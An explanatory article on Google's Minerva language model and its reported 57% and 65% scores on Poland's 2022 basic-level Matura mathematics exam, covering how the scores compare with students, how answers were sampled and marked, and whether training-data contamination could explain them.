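# Google's Minerva language model and Poland's 2022 Matura mathematics exam

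## The exam, the reported score and the students it was compared with

Minerva is a language model that Google researchers presented in June 2022. They built it to answer mathematics and science questions by writing out solutions step by step. Most of their tests used problem sets that other researchers had compiled for testing machines, but they also used an exam written for people, the mathematics paper of the Matura, Poland's national school-leaving exam, which universities use for admission. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) report that the version with about 62 billion parameters (Minerva 62B) scored 57%, "which happened to be the national average in 2021". The largest version, with about 540 billion parameters (Minerva 540B), scored 65%.

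A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are short words or parts of words. The program writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Its parameters are the numbers that determine those likelihoods. In training, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text, the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher likelihood, without anyone programming in the rules of algebra.

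Minerva began as PaLM, a general language model that Google presented in April 2022. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained three sizes of PaLM further on a dataset of 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, roughly half from web pages with formulas and half from scientific preprints. The largest model did better on the Polish exam than the middle one, although it was trained on far fewer of these tokens (26 billion against 109 billion) and the researchers call it "highly undertrained".

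Minerva's main benchmark was MATH, a set of about 12,000 competition-style problems for middle and high school students that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. One problem, at the fourth of five difficulty levels, is to find where the line through (5, 10) parallel to y = 4x + 6 crosses the y-axis (the answer is −10).

### The basic-level paper of 5 May 2022

Poland's Central Examination Board, known by its Polish initials CKE, sets two mathematics papers for the Matura. Every candidate must take the basic level. The extended level is harder and optional. In the two sentences that give Minerva's scores, Lewkowycz and colleagues mention only the "National Math Exam in Poland", with no level and no year. Elsewhere they print Minerva 540B's answer to a question from May 2022, which asks for a proof that

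$$\frac{a^2+b^2}{2} > \left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2$$

whenever a and b are different numbers. The same inequality is task 31 in *Zasady oceniania rozwiązań zadań* (2022), CKE's marking scheme for the basic-level paper of 5 May 2022. The researchers also put the number of candidates at about 270,000 a year, which fits the basic level and is more than three times too many for the extended one. So the scores very probably refer to that basic-level paper, and its date will matter again for whether the model could have seen the questions.

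The examination board in Kraków describes the exam paper in *Sprawozdanie za rok 2022* (2022), its report on the surrounding region of Małopolska. The paper was worth 45 points. It had 28 closed tasks, which were multiple-choice questions with one right answer, worth one point each. The other 17 points came from seven open tasks, for which candidates wrote out their working and an examiner marked it. Six of the open tasks needed a short solution and one needed a longer one.

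The closed tasks covered:

- powers, roots, logarithms and percentages
- linear equations and inequalities, functions and their graphs
- arithmetic and geometric sequences
- elementary trigonometry, plane figures and simple solids
- lines, midpoints and distances in the coordinate plane
- counting, means and medians

One open task was to solve 3x² − 2x − 16 ≥ 0, and another was to add up the first hundred terms of an arithmetic sequence whose first term is −1 and whose fourth is 8. The others were the proof, a problem on finding the formula of a quadratic function, and one problem each on trigonometry, similar triangles and probability. Calculus appears only at the extended level.

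Most of the exam is routine work, but candidates in Małopolska found some tasks hard. They earned 88% of the available points on the question about means and medians, 33% on similar triangles and 27% on the proof, the lowest figure for any task. Candidates could use a sheet of formulas, a ruler, compasses and a simple calculator, while Minerva had no calculator.

Official documents disagree about the working time, but the ten-minute difference does not affect the comparison with Minerva. The Kraków board gives 180 minutes. The cover of CKE's basic-level paper of August 2021, *Egzamin maturalny z matematyki* (2021), which also had 35 tasks and 45 points, gives 170. CKE's slides on the 2022 results, *Wstępne informacje o wynikach egzaminu maturalnego przeprowadzonego w terminie głównym 2022* (2022), state that the basic paper had fewer tasks than those of 2015–2020 but the same working time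 as in earlier years, which favours 170 minutes. The Kraków figure may be a slip, since the board also lists 180 minutes for the extended paper and gives two different dates for that paper.

The pass mark is 30%, or 14 points, which a candidate can earn by answering half of the closed tasks correctly. Guessing at random among four options would earn about 7 points, or 16%. All 28 closed tasks together are worth 62%, so a candidate could in principle reach 57%, but not 65%, without solving any open tasks.

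Minerva's reported scores of 57% and 65% do not correspond to any whole number of points out of 45. A candidate with 25 points gets 56%, with 26 points 58%, with 29 points 64% and with 30 points 67%. Minerva's percentages presumably come from a total other than 45, or from averaging several attempts or markings, but the two sentences about the exam do not show which.

### How close 57% was to the average

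Lewkowycz and colleagues compared Minerva's score on what appears to be the 2022 exam with the average for 2021. CKE did not publish the 2022 results until 5 July, after their paper was out. The results for the two years can now be compared.

CKE's preliminary reports for 2021 and 2022, both titled *Wstępne informacje o wynikach egzaminu maturalnego przeprowadzonego w terminie głównym*, give national means on the basic level of 56% and 58% respectively. The 2021 mean is one point below the figure in the Minerva paper. The researchers cite a different CKE document, a table of percentiles, and the gap could come from a difference in rounding or in which candidates CKE counted. In both years the median was the same as the mean. Results differ somewhat by region, and Małopolska's mean in 2022 was 61%.

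How much a gap of a point or two matters depends on how widely the scores spread. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean. In 2022 it was 26 percentage points. Subtracting the mean from a score and dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$\frac{57-58}{26} \approx -0.04 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{65-58}{26} \approx +0.27.$$

The table shows the same calculation for 2021 and for the two main types of school in 2022. The last two columns are in standard deviations from each group's mean.

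| Group | Candidates | Mean | Standard deviation | Position of 57% | Position of 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2021 | 274,141 | 56% | 27 | +0.04 | +0.33 |
| All, 2022 | 269,898 | 58% | 26 | −0.04 | +0.27 |
| General secondary schools, 2022 | 165,178 | 63% | 26 | −0.23 | +0.08 |
| Technical secondary schools, 2022 | 104,296 | 49% | 23 | +0.35 | +0.70 |

The phrase about the national average is therefore accurate for the country as a whole. Using 2021 or 2022 makes no practical difference, nor does whether the 2021 mean was 56% or 57%. One percentage point on the 2022 paper is less than half a mark.

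Standard deviations are slightly awkward here because the scores do not cluster around the middle as in a bell curve. In Małopolska the most common score was 100%. CKE also publishes a ranking in nine classes, which avoids this problem. In the 2022 edition, *Skale staninowe wyników* (2022), the middle class runs from 48% to 62%, with about 40% of candidates below it and 40% above. Minerva 62B's score falls in this class. Minerva 540B's 65% is near the bottom of the next class, "above average", which runs from 63% to 80%, so it scored higher than a little over 60% of candidates. Both scores fall in the same classes on the 2021 scale, *Skale staninowe wyników* (2021).

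The gap between the two models' scores calls for more caution than the gap between either score and the students' average. The models are eight percentage points apart, which is fewer than four marks. If a model had a 57% chance of success on each of the 35 tasks, independently of the others, luck alone would typically move its total by eight percentage points or more in either direction. The students' average doesn't have this problem because it comes from about 270,000 scripts. A single exam is enough to place a model near the middle of the candidates, but not to distinguish 57% from 65% with any confidence. However, the larger model also did better on MATH, which has thousands of problems.

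### Who the average candidate is

The average over all candidates includes people with very different reasons for taking the exam, because the basic level is compulsory whatever they plan to study next. In 2022 about 88% of final-year pupils in the schools that lead to the Matura sat all the compulsory exams. A candidate who plans to study history may need only 30% in mathematics, and 18% of candidates scored below that. Average scores at the two main types of school also differed by 14 percentage points. Minerva 62B scored below the average pupil at a general secondary school and clearly above the average pupil at a technical one.

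CKE's figures cover only people who took the Matura for the first time that year, so those resitting the exam do not lower the average. CKE excused 97 finalists and prize-winners of the mathematics olympiad from the exam and gave them full marks, but they were too few to change the average much.

Candidates who want to show more than basic competence also take the extended level. In 2022, 74,704 did so, a little over a quarter of the number who sat the basic paper. The extended exam includes derivatives, limits, optimisation problems and harder proofs. The mean score was 33%, and half of the candidates scored 26% or below. A score of 57% would have put a candidate in CKE's "high" class, ahead of roughly 77% of the others. Lewkowycz and colleagues report no Minerva score on the extended exam. The basic-level average of 58% includes these stronger students, but they are a minority of the candidates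 it covers.

### "Well below human performance"

In their paper's discussion of possible effects on society, Lewkowycz and colleagues write that the model's performance "is still well below human performance". One reader objected in an online forum that the larger model had beaten the average candidate on the Polish exam. The reader added that many people are at their mathematical best when they leave school, so the model might well beat the average adult in the United States too. Another participant replied that mathematically inclined students take the higher level and that many students taking the basic exam just want to pass.

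The disagreement is mostly about which humans are meant. The researchers specify neither a group of people nor a test. On the Matura, the objection is right, because Minerva's 65% is above the mean scores of 56% in 2021 and 58% in 2022. Extending the comparison to American adults is a guess, since none of them sat the exam, though not an unreasonable one. People who last studied this mathematics twenty years ago would probably do worse than pupils who have just spent months revising it.

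MATH gives the researchers' remark better support. When Hendrycks and colleagues published the dataset, they gave six university students an hour to solve 20 of its problems by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 40% right, one who was indifferent to it got 65%, and two who liked it got 70% and 75%. A regular at the United States national olympiad and a three-time gold medallist at the international one each got 90%. On the full test, Minerva 540B scored 33.6% with a single solution to each problem, which is lower than all six students. It scored 50.3% when the researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, which is higher than only the student who got 40%.

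Six people are far too few for a reliable average, and Hendrycks and colleagues called the comparison rough. Unlike the basic-level Matura, it shows how the model does on competition problems against people who chose to go to university and, in most of these cases, enjoy mathematics or are very good at it. Minerva did worse than they did, in some cases much worse. The extended level would have offered a similar comparison with 74,704 candidates instead of six.

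## How Minerva's answers were produced and marked

At the Matura, each candidate hands in one script, and an examiner reads the working of the open tasks. For benchmark problems, a program marked Minerva's solutions by checking only the final answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues describe that process in enough detail for others to repeat it. Their account of the Polish exam is a short appendix of mostly sample solutions, and it omits several details that affect how to interpret the 57% score.

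### From a question to a final answer

When the researchers tested Minerva on MATH, they put the same four solved problems, known as a few-shot prompt, before each new one. One of the four asks how many times Terrell must lift two 15-pound weights to lift the same total weight as lifting two 20-pound weights 12 times. The worked solution finds a total of 480 pounds, divides it by 30 and ends with "Final Answer: The final answer is $16$. I hope it is correct."

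A language model tends to continue a text in the same style, so after four examples like this it usually writes out the steps of a solution, known as a chain of thought, and ends with the same wording. The steps also help the model, because it can use an intermediate result it has written, such as 480, in later steps. The input could be up to 1,024 tokens long and the solution up to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words.

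Minerva had no access to a calculator or other program, so it did its arithmetic by predicting tokens. In a separate test with much larger numbers than those in the Matura tasks, Minerva 540B correctly added ten-digit numbers over 80% of the time, but 18-digit numbers only a little over 20% of the time.

There are two ways to get a solution out of the model. In greedy decoding, the program picks the most likely token at every step, which gives one solution per problem. In sampling, it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so that repeated attempts differ. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Lewkowycz and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which changes the probability p of each token to

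$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/0.6}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/0.6}}.$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, this changes them to about 73%, 23% and 4%. The program then keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches 95%. Here it drops the third token, which raises the other two to about 76% and 24%. The solutions still vary, but the model rarely picks a very unlikely token.

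Given many solutions to the same problem, the researchers could take a majority vote by choosing the most common final answer. Suppose a model writes ten solutions for the sum of the first hundred terms of the arithmetic sequence from the Polish exam, which is 14,750. Four solutions end in 14,750, two in 15,150, and the other four in four different numbers. The vote gives 14,750, although six of the ten solutions are wrong. But if five solutions had contained the same mistake and ended in 15,150, the vote would have given that wrong answer, and drawing more samples would probably not have helped.

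Dyer and Gur-Ari explained in *Minerva* (2022), the announcement on Google's research blog, that sampled solutions often reach the same answer by different steps. Choosing the most common answer by vote helps because wrong answers tend to be scattered while right ones agree. On the MATH benchmark, the researchers drew 256 solutions per problem from Minerva 62B and 64 from Minerva 540B. Drawing more than 64 improved results very little.

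To mark a solution, a program finds the closing phrase and extracts the answer. It removes units, currency signs and the commas in large numbers, then passes the result to SymPy, an algebra program. SymPy subtracts one answer from the other and simplifies the difference. If the result is zero, the solution is marked correct, so 1/√3 and √3/3 count as the same answer. If SymPy takes more than five seconds, the solution is marked wrong. These steps mainly prevent right answers from being rejected because they are in an unexpected form. SymPy added about one percentage point to Minerva's scores on MATH. A right answer gets full credit regardless of the working.

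### What is known about the Polish run

The appendix on the Polish exam confirms that Minerva was tested on the May 2022 exam, and the tasks printed there include several from the basic level. In *Minerva*, a thread on a theorem-proving forum, one of the researchers, Wu (2022), also gives the 65% as a score on the 2022 exam.

Minerva reads only text, so the researchers skipped three closed tasks that rely on graphs. Two of these were presumably tasks 9 and 10, which test reading a value from a function's graph and shifting a graph, according to CKE's marking scheme, *Zasady oceniania rozwiązań zadań*. Lewkowycz and colleagues do not identify the third. *Sprawozdanie za rok 2022* records that candidates in Małopolska earned 67% of the points on task 9 and 46% on task 10, against an average of 61% on the whole exam. Leaving those two out would have made the exam very slightly easier.

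The researchers "loosely" reworded the other closed tasks as text questions, and the model wrote a solution and an answer instead of choosing a letter. Six of the seven closed tasks they print still list the four options. Candidates can rule out options or guess, but Minerva benefited less from them. For example, when asked whether a number b was 9, −9, −4 or 4, Minerva 62B answered 6, which was not an option.

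The printed tasks are in English, and one gives the price of a plot of land in US dollars. The researchers do not say who translated them. They credit eight team members with collecting the test problems and running the evaluations, but do not say who worked on the exam.

The model solved 19 (73%) of the 26 closed tasks it attempted. Random guessing would get six or seven. Lewkowycz and colleagues do not say whether this was Minerva 62B or 540B. They count 29 closed and six open tasks, while CKE counts 28 and seven. Both counts total 35, so the researchers may have treated one open task as closed.

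It is also unclear whether the scores come from single solutions or from voting. Voting could have made a large difference, since it raised both models' scores on MATH by about 16 percentage points. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Lewkowycz and colleagues print one solution from the Polish exam and state that they used the MATH prompt and a vote over 256 samples for it. But the exam solutions in the preprint's appendix end with "Final solution", while the examples in the MATH prompt use "Final Answer". Since a model usually copies the wording of its examples, this suggests a different prompt, unless someone edited the solutions for print.

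Lewkowycz and colleagues do not say who marked the open tasks, or by what rules. CKE's marking scheme is dated 28 June 2022, and Google announced Minerva on 30 June, so whoever marked the solutions almost certainly did not have the official scheme. The researchers acknowledge that the test was limited and write that a more complete one should put tasks from earlier exams in the prompt and cover other years' papers. They leave this for future work.

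### Which total gives 57% and 65%

Neither reported score fits the official total of 45 points, so the researchers may have used a different total. The appendix suggests a few possible totals, and the table shows how close each comes to the two reported scores.

| Total | Closest to 57% | Closest to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 45 points (official) | 26 points, 57.8% | 29 points, 64.4% |
| 42 points (without the three skipped tasks) | 24 points, 57.1% | 27 points, 64.3% |
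| 35 tasks, one mark each | 20 tasks, 57.1% | 23 tasks, 65.7% |
| 32 attempted tasks, one mark each | 18 tasks, 56.3% | 21 tasks, 65.6% |
| 46 points (29 closed tasks and 17 points for open ones) | 26 points, 56.5% | 30 points, 65.2% |

Only the last total gives both scores with ordinary rounding. It combines the researchers' count of closed tasks with CKE's points for the open ones, which would be a mistake. The match may well be a coincidence. A total of 35 also gives both scores if the researchers dropped the decimals instead of rounding. They could equally have given half marks or averaged several runs, which would make almost any percentage possible.

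How the researchers counted the skipped tasks matters more than the rounding. If they counted the skipped tasks as failed on the official scale, Minerva 540B's score of 65% means that it earned about 70% of the points on the tasks it attempted, and Minerva 62B's 57% means about 61%. If they left the skipped tasks out of the total, the reported scores cover only the attempted tasks.

### Marking the open tasks

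An examiner can give a solution more or fewer points than a program that checks only the final answer. Minerva 62B correctly found that the terms go up by 3 and that the sum of the hundred terms is 150 · 101 − 400, but it did not subtract the 400 and wrongly answered 15,150. The program would give this solution no points, but under *Zasady oceniania rozwiązań zadań*, a candidate gets one of the two points for finding the difference of 3.

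Another task was to find the probability that two numbers drawn from 1 to 9, with replacement, have the product 24. Minerva 62B correctly counted 81 possible pairs but found only one with the right product, (6, 4). It missed (4, 6), (3, 8) and (8, 3), so it answered 1/81 instead of 4/81. The official scheme again gives one of two points, for counting the 81 pairs. Minerva 540B solved both tasks completely. The two points of partial credit are over 4% of the exam's total and more than half the gap between the two models' reported scores, so the choice of marking rules could have changed that gap noticeably.

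The marking scheme gives less credit than a program would for answers without working. A candidate who writes only "4/81" gets one point out of two, as does one who writes only "72°" in the task on similar triangles.

For two points, candidates had to prove that (a² + b²)/2 > ((a + b)/2)² for any two different numbers a and b. This was the task on which candidates in Małopolska did worst. In the preprint, Minerva 540B expands the square on the right, clears the fractions and moves every term to the left, with a sign between the lines showing that each is equivalent to the one before. It ends with (a − b)² > 0, which it says "is true, because the square of a real number is positive". The algebra is correct, but the reason given for the last step is wrong, because the square of zero is zero. The inequality holds only because a and b are different, which the proof never uses.

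The conference version has a proof by Minerva 62B instead:

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{a^2+b^2}{2} &> \left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2\\
\frac{a^2+b^2}{2} &> \frac{a^2+2ab+b^2}{4}\\
2a^2+2b^2 &> a^2+2ab+b^2\\
a^2-2ab+b^2 &> 0\\
(a-b)^2 &> 0
\end{aligned}$$

The smaller model's proof ends with the words "which is true for all a and b", but this is false whenever a = b. If both are 3, for example, the original inequality becomes 9 > 9. The proof also leaves out the signs showing that each line is equivalent to the one before, so it appears to start from the statement it is supposed to prove.

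CKE's solution uses nearly the same algebra, then concludes that because a − b is not zero, its square is positive and the original inequality is true. The scheme gives one point for reaching (a − b)² > 0 by equivalent steps, and the second only for a correct conclusion that refers to the assumption that a and b differ. On that basis, each of Minerva's proofs deserves one point out of two, which is still more than the average of about half a point among candidates in Małopolska.

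A program that compares final answers cannot tell a valid proof from an invalid one, because the task states the conclusion in advance and both can end in the same line. Majority voting has the same problem, because it groups solutions by their final answers and a proof has none. Lewkowycz and colleagues write that voting is less suited to theorem proving, so it is unclear how they chose Minerva 62B's proof by a vote. They also left proofs out of the set of university problems they compiled. Wu called the lack of verification a clear limitation, especially for proofs. Someone therefore had to read Minerva's proof on the exam, and the score depends slightly on how strict that person was about the case a = b.

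### Right answers with wrong working

On tasks with a final answer, a solution can reach the right answer through wrong or incomplete reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this a false positive. One of their examples asks how many whole numbers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. The list contains 226 numbers, of which four are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. Minerva 62B cubed 25 and 250 and concluded from the sizes of the results that there were four cubes. It then subtracted 4 from 226 and got 222, which the answer-checking program marks as correct.

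To find out how often Minerva reaches a right answer through faulty reasoning, the researchers read the 62B model's solutions to 100 MATH problems, 20 from each of the five difficulty levels. Among solutions with a right answer, they found faulty reasoning in fewer than 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. They estimate the rate for the whole benchmark at 8%, since the model gets far more of the easy problems right than the hard ones. The samples are small. Judging by the round percentages, the researchers probably read 20 correct answers per level, so the 30% at level 5 would be six solutions.

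False positives probably had little effect on the Polish score. CKE also ignores the working on closed tasks, so a candidate who reaches the right option by bad reasoning still gets the point. The researchers add that the reasoning was valid in most of the 19 closed tasks the model solved. Faulty reasoning would therefore affect marks only on the open tasks, which are worth 17 points. A model with 19 points from closed tasks would need about ten more to reach 65% on the official scale. If 8% of those ten depended on faulty reasoning, a strict examiner would deduct less than one point, and even at 30% the deduction would be about three.

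The researchers also sorted the model's mistakes by type, mainly for the smallest version of Minerva, which has 8 billion parameters. They examined 201 MATH problems that this version got wrong and Minerva 62B got right. The main fault was incorrect reasoning in 82 of them, incorrect calculation in 70, a misunderstanding of the question in 22, and a false fact in 16. Invented mathematical objects and answers with almost no working were rare. Minerva 62B's mistakes were also mostly in reasoning and calculation, but there were only 15 problems that it got wrong and the smallest model got right. Dyer and Gur-Ari put the split between reasoning and calculation errors at about half and half.

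Minerva 62B's printed mistakes on the exam look similar. Forgetting to subtract 400 is a calculation error, and overlooking three of the four pairs is a reasoning error. The model made a stranger mistake when it answered 6 for b in a task about a line through the origin, (−2, 6) and (3, b). It tried to work out the slope from the origin alone, wrote it as 0/0 and took that to be 0. A line with slope 0 through (−2, 6) has height 6 everywhere, which gave b = 6, but such a line misses the origin. Minerva 540B used the slope between the origin and (−2, 6), which is −3, and correctly got −9.

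## Whether Minerva could have seen the questions

A language model trained on an exam question and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to solve the question. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their solutions in a model's training data, and how much it matters depends on how closely the training text matches the test. For example, one exam task was to add up the first hundred terms of the arithmetic sequence with first term −1 and fourth term 8. The training data could contain this exact task, a near copy with first term 2 and fourth term 14, or only the general method, for example in a textbook chapter on arithmetic sequences.

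In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call near copies semantic duplicates, which they define as training examples that share the logic of a test question, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. An exact copy can make a right answer worthless as evidence of ability. A near copy is harder to judge because the model still has to work out the new numbers. Learning the general method is not contamination, since pupils prepare for the exam in the same way.

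### An exam newer than the training data

If the exam took place after the researchers had collected the training data, those data cannot contain an exact copy of its questions. These are the known dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Latest scientific preprints in Minerva's training data |
| January 2022 | Date of the mathematical web pages in the training data |
| 4 April 2022 | Google announces PaLM |
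| 5 May 2022 | Candidates sit the basic-level paper |
| 29 June 2022 | The Minerva paper appears |

The newest material that Lewkowycz and colleagues added is therefore more than three months older than the exam. This rules out exact copies of the exam if the scores refer to the 2022 exam and no newer text entered the training data by another route.

The appendix on the Polish exam confirms that Minerva was tested on the 2022 paper. The year matters because the May 2021 paper had been out for eight months by January 2022, so the web pages Minerva was trained on could have included its questions and solutions.

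PaLM's training data are less well documented. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) lists web documents, books, Wikipedia, conversations and computer code, but gives no cut-off date. But it reported PaLM's test results a month before the exam, so the training data must be older than that. The researchers also trained Minerva on some general text from PaLM's dataset. *FreshLLMs* (2023) reports that PaLM and other models, tested in April 2023, were much less accurate on questions about recent events, including those since 2022. That fits an early cut-off but does not establish the month.

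Stated cut-offs are not always reliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated from models' answers where their knowledge ends. For one version of GPT-3.5, OpenAI states a cut-off of September 2021, but the test gave two dates, September 2021 and April 2022. For something similar to have happened with Minerva, Google's researchers would have had to collect new pages after 5 May, contrary to their own description, then train the largest model, which took 29 days, and test it by 29 June. That would just about fit into the 55 days available, but there is no sign that they did it.

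### Past papers and standard problems

Minerva may have seen near copies of the questions, because the Matura follows a published syllabus and its tasks resemble those of earlier years. CKE keeps past papers and answer keys on its website. *LLMzSzŁ* (Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues, 2025) uses this archive to compile almost 19,000 closed tasks from Polish school and vocational exams.

The inequality that candidates had to prove is a standard one too. Textbooks usually state it with ≥ instead of >, and that version holds for all a and b. Minerva 62B's closing words, "true for all a and b", would have been correct for it. The model may have been reproducing a proof from its training data, although a pupil who had never seen such a proof could make the same mistake.

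Lewkowycz and colleagues are unlikely to have collected Polish past papers, because they kept only English web pages with formulas in certain formats. CKE publishes its exams as PDF files, and Jassem and colleagues found that many of these are scans without readable text and that the answers are in separate files. Polish revision websites could have been in PaLM's original data, 22% of which was not in English, but Narang and Chowdhery do not say how much of this was Polish.

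The English filter is less effective at excluding near copies from other countries. Pupils in many countries solve quadratic inequalities and add up arithmetic sequences, and English-language homework sites contain many such problems.

A model may do badly on an exam even if the questions are online. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tried Minerva on problems from India's 2020 engineering entrance exam, which was old enough to be in the training data. Minerva solved at least one, but the researchers judged the problems to be beyond its abilities. Jassem and colleagues tested the 2024 model Mistral Large on closed mathematics tasks from Polish high school exams of 2015–2023. It averaged 44%, although all of these exams were older than the model. The test took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer and did not let it write out any working, so the result is not comparable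 with Minerva's.

### Three memorisation tests on MATH

Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in three ways, all on the MATH benchmark. They report no such test on the Polish exam. They picked the MATH problems using Minerva 62B's results, so the tests are less informative about the 540B model.

One test was a search of the training data. From the problems that Minerva 62B had solved, the researchers took the 100 on which its sampled answers agreed most, because strong agreement could be a sign of memorisation. They divided the mathematical web pages into passages of 500 characters and compared these with the problems and their solutions. For this they used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short runs of words two texts share. They then read the 250 documents with the highest scores. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100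 problems. (The paper's appendix gives different figures, 500 words per passage and 500 passages read.)

The search covered neither the preprints nor PaLM's original data, and a comparison of wording can miss a problem that someone has rephrased. It may also have missed some closer copies. In *Llemma* (2023), researchers who built an open model along similar lines looked for runs of 30 words that appeared in both MATH and their own training data. They found matches for about 7% of the test problems. At that rate, 100 random problems would include about seven with a match, and the chance of there being none would be

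$$0.93^{100} \approx 0.0007.$$

Minerva was trained on a different collection of web pages, and the 100 problems were not a random sample, so there may have been no copies to find. But the contrast is large enough to cast some doubt on the search.

Matches did not clearly help the open model. At the hardest level of MATH, its 34-billion-parameter version solved 6.1% of the problems with a match and 6.4% of the others. At the easiest level, it solved 73% of the problems with a match and 62% of the others, but only 11 problems at that level had a match.

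Lewkowycz and colleagues also altered 20 problems that Minerva 62B had solved by majority vote. In one, Jenny doubles her free throws at each basketball practice and makes 48 at the fifth. The answer, the number she made at the first, is three. In one altered version, the researchers replaced free throws with three-pointers. In another, they changed the numbers so that Jenny triples her free throws each time and makes 54 at the third practice, which changes the answer to six.

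The researchers generated 64 solutions to each version. Slightly rewording the problems or changing their numbers did not clearly lower accuracy. Larger changes, such as turning Jenny into a tennis player who serves aces, lowered it somewhat. The researchers did not take this as clear evidence of memorisation, because larger changes made it harder to keep the problems equally difficult.

This test detects exact copies well, because a model that had memorised the answer "three" would fail when the numbers changed. But it is likely to miss near copies, since a model trained on many versions of Jenny's problem would handle new numbers easily. Twenty problems are also too few to reveal a small drop in accuracy.

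For the remaining test, the researchers compared Minerva 62B's solutions, 256 per problem, with the reference solutions in MATH. For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one correct solution had a BLEU score of 80 or more. These solutions tended to be short. One of them reads

$$\left|\frac{a}{b}\right| = \frac{|a|}{|b|} = \frac{6}{4} = \frac{3}{2},$$

and there are few other ways to write that. The researchers then discarded the solutions most similar to the references and repeated the majority vote. Accuracy held up even when they kept only solutions with fairly low similarity.

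This makes it unlikely that Minerva got its score by memorising reference solutions, but it could have memorised other solutions to the same problems. The *Llemma* researchers read 100 of the web pages that matched a MATH problem. One had the reference solution, and 49 had a different solution with the same answer. A comparison with the reference solutions could easily have missed copying from any of those 49.

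### Later tests with new and altered problems

Several groups have since tested models on questions newer than their training data. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) describes a test on South Korea's national university entrance exam. The researchers digitised the questions as soon as the exam ended, so that no model could have trained on them. For *MathArena* (2025), researchers tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held that year. They found substantial progress in mathematics and confirmed that contamination had affected earlier benchmarks.

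Other researchers alter existing problems and measure how far scores fall, with varying results. According to *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), which lists MATH among the benchmarks that could be contaminated, a group that changed the numbers in MATH problems in 2024 found a significant discrepancy in models' scores. For *MathConstruct* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o reword a set of olympiad-style problems and compared 12 models on both versions. Only o1-mini's scores differed noticeably, by 4.0 ± 3.6 percentage points, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing 12 models. They had already modified the problems when they compiled the set, so they expected little contamination.

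Near copies can have a larger effect. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for near copies of programming problems. They found at least one for every problem in a set of basic Python exercises and for 76% of the problems in a harder set. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the near copies.

They also trained models on near copies of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at a realistic rate of about 4 per 10,000 training examples. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, although the models had seen no copies of those problems. In further experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks. Training on texts that resembled the test problems but were not near copies brought almost no gain.

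Near copies of earlier Matura tasks could have helped Minerva in the same way, even though the 2022 paper was new. A gain of ten percentage points would be four or five marks, more than the gap between the two models. But Spiesberger and colleagues measured this gain with later models on reasoning problems, so it may not apply to Minerva and school mathematics.

Lewkowycz and colleagues trained the smallest version of Minerva further on MATH's training problems, which are similar to the test problems but separate from them. Its best score afterwards was 13.4%, down from 14.1%, while the same training raised the smallest PaLM model's score from 1.5% to 5.6%. Practice on similar problems may do little for a model that already knows the mathematics, or Minerva may have already had that practice from problems on the web pages in its training data.

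If near copies of the questions in its training data raised Minerva's score, the 57% would overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar mathematics. The comparison with the pupils' average would still be reasonably fair, because pupils also practise on similar problems and many work through past papers.

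## What the score showed about language models before GPT-4

Before Minerva, the best published score on MATH was 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues had reached it in 2021 with a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and concluded that, if the trend continued, larger models would not be enough without better algorithms. According to Dyer and Gur-Ari, many people in 2022 still believed solving such problems would take new architectures, access to tools such as a Python interpreter, or perhaps a deeper change of approach.

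*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and one of the creators of MATH, commissioned in 2021. Forecasters predicted the best score on MATH and three other benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Their central forecast for MATH in 2022 was 12.7%. They did not expect a score above 50% until 2025, but Minerva 540B reached 50.3% in 2022.

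The size of that error was partly due to timing. Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the date the forecast was for. If Google had waited a week, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic. But other forecasters were surprised too. In a separate tournament in mid-2022, forecasters with strong records on general questions at first gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be 55% or lower. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, though some may have run out of time to take it into account.

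The figure of 6.9% was also out of date by June 2022. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, and it solved 19.1% of the problems with one attempt at each. Minerva 540B solved 33.6% on the same basis. The improvement from 19.1% to 33.6% is large, but much smaller than the one from 6.9% to 50.3%.

### Where the improvement came from

Minerva had the same architecture as PaLM, learned in the same way and used no external tools. Its main novelty was the text the researchers used to train it further.

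Ordinary programs for cleaning web pages often remove the symbols and formatting that give a formula its meaning. On many pages, formulas are written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that mathematicians use, inside tags that normally hold computer code. A program that deletes these tags and their contents would turn "Since x² = 9, there are two solutions" into "Since , there are two solutions". A model trained on text like this can learn the style of mathematical writing but not much mathematics.

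Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore looked for pages whose source code contained signs of mathematical notation and extracted the formulas before removing the rest of the formatting. This worked for about 80% of the pages. Most of the others used a different notation, which the researchers discarded. This produced 17.5 billion tokens of web text.

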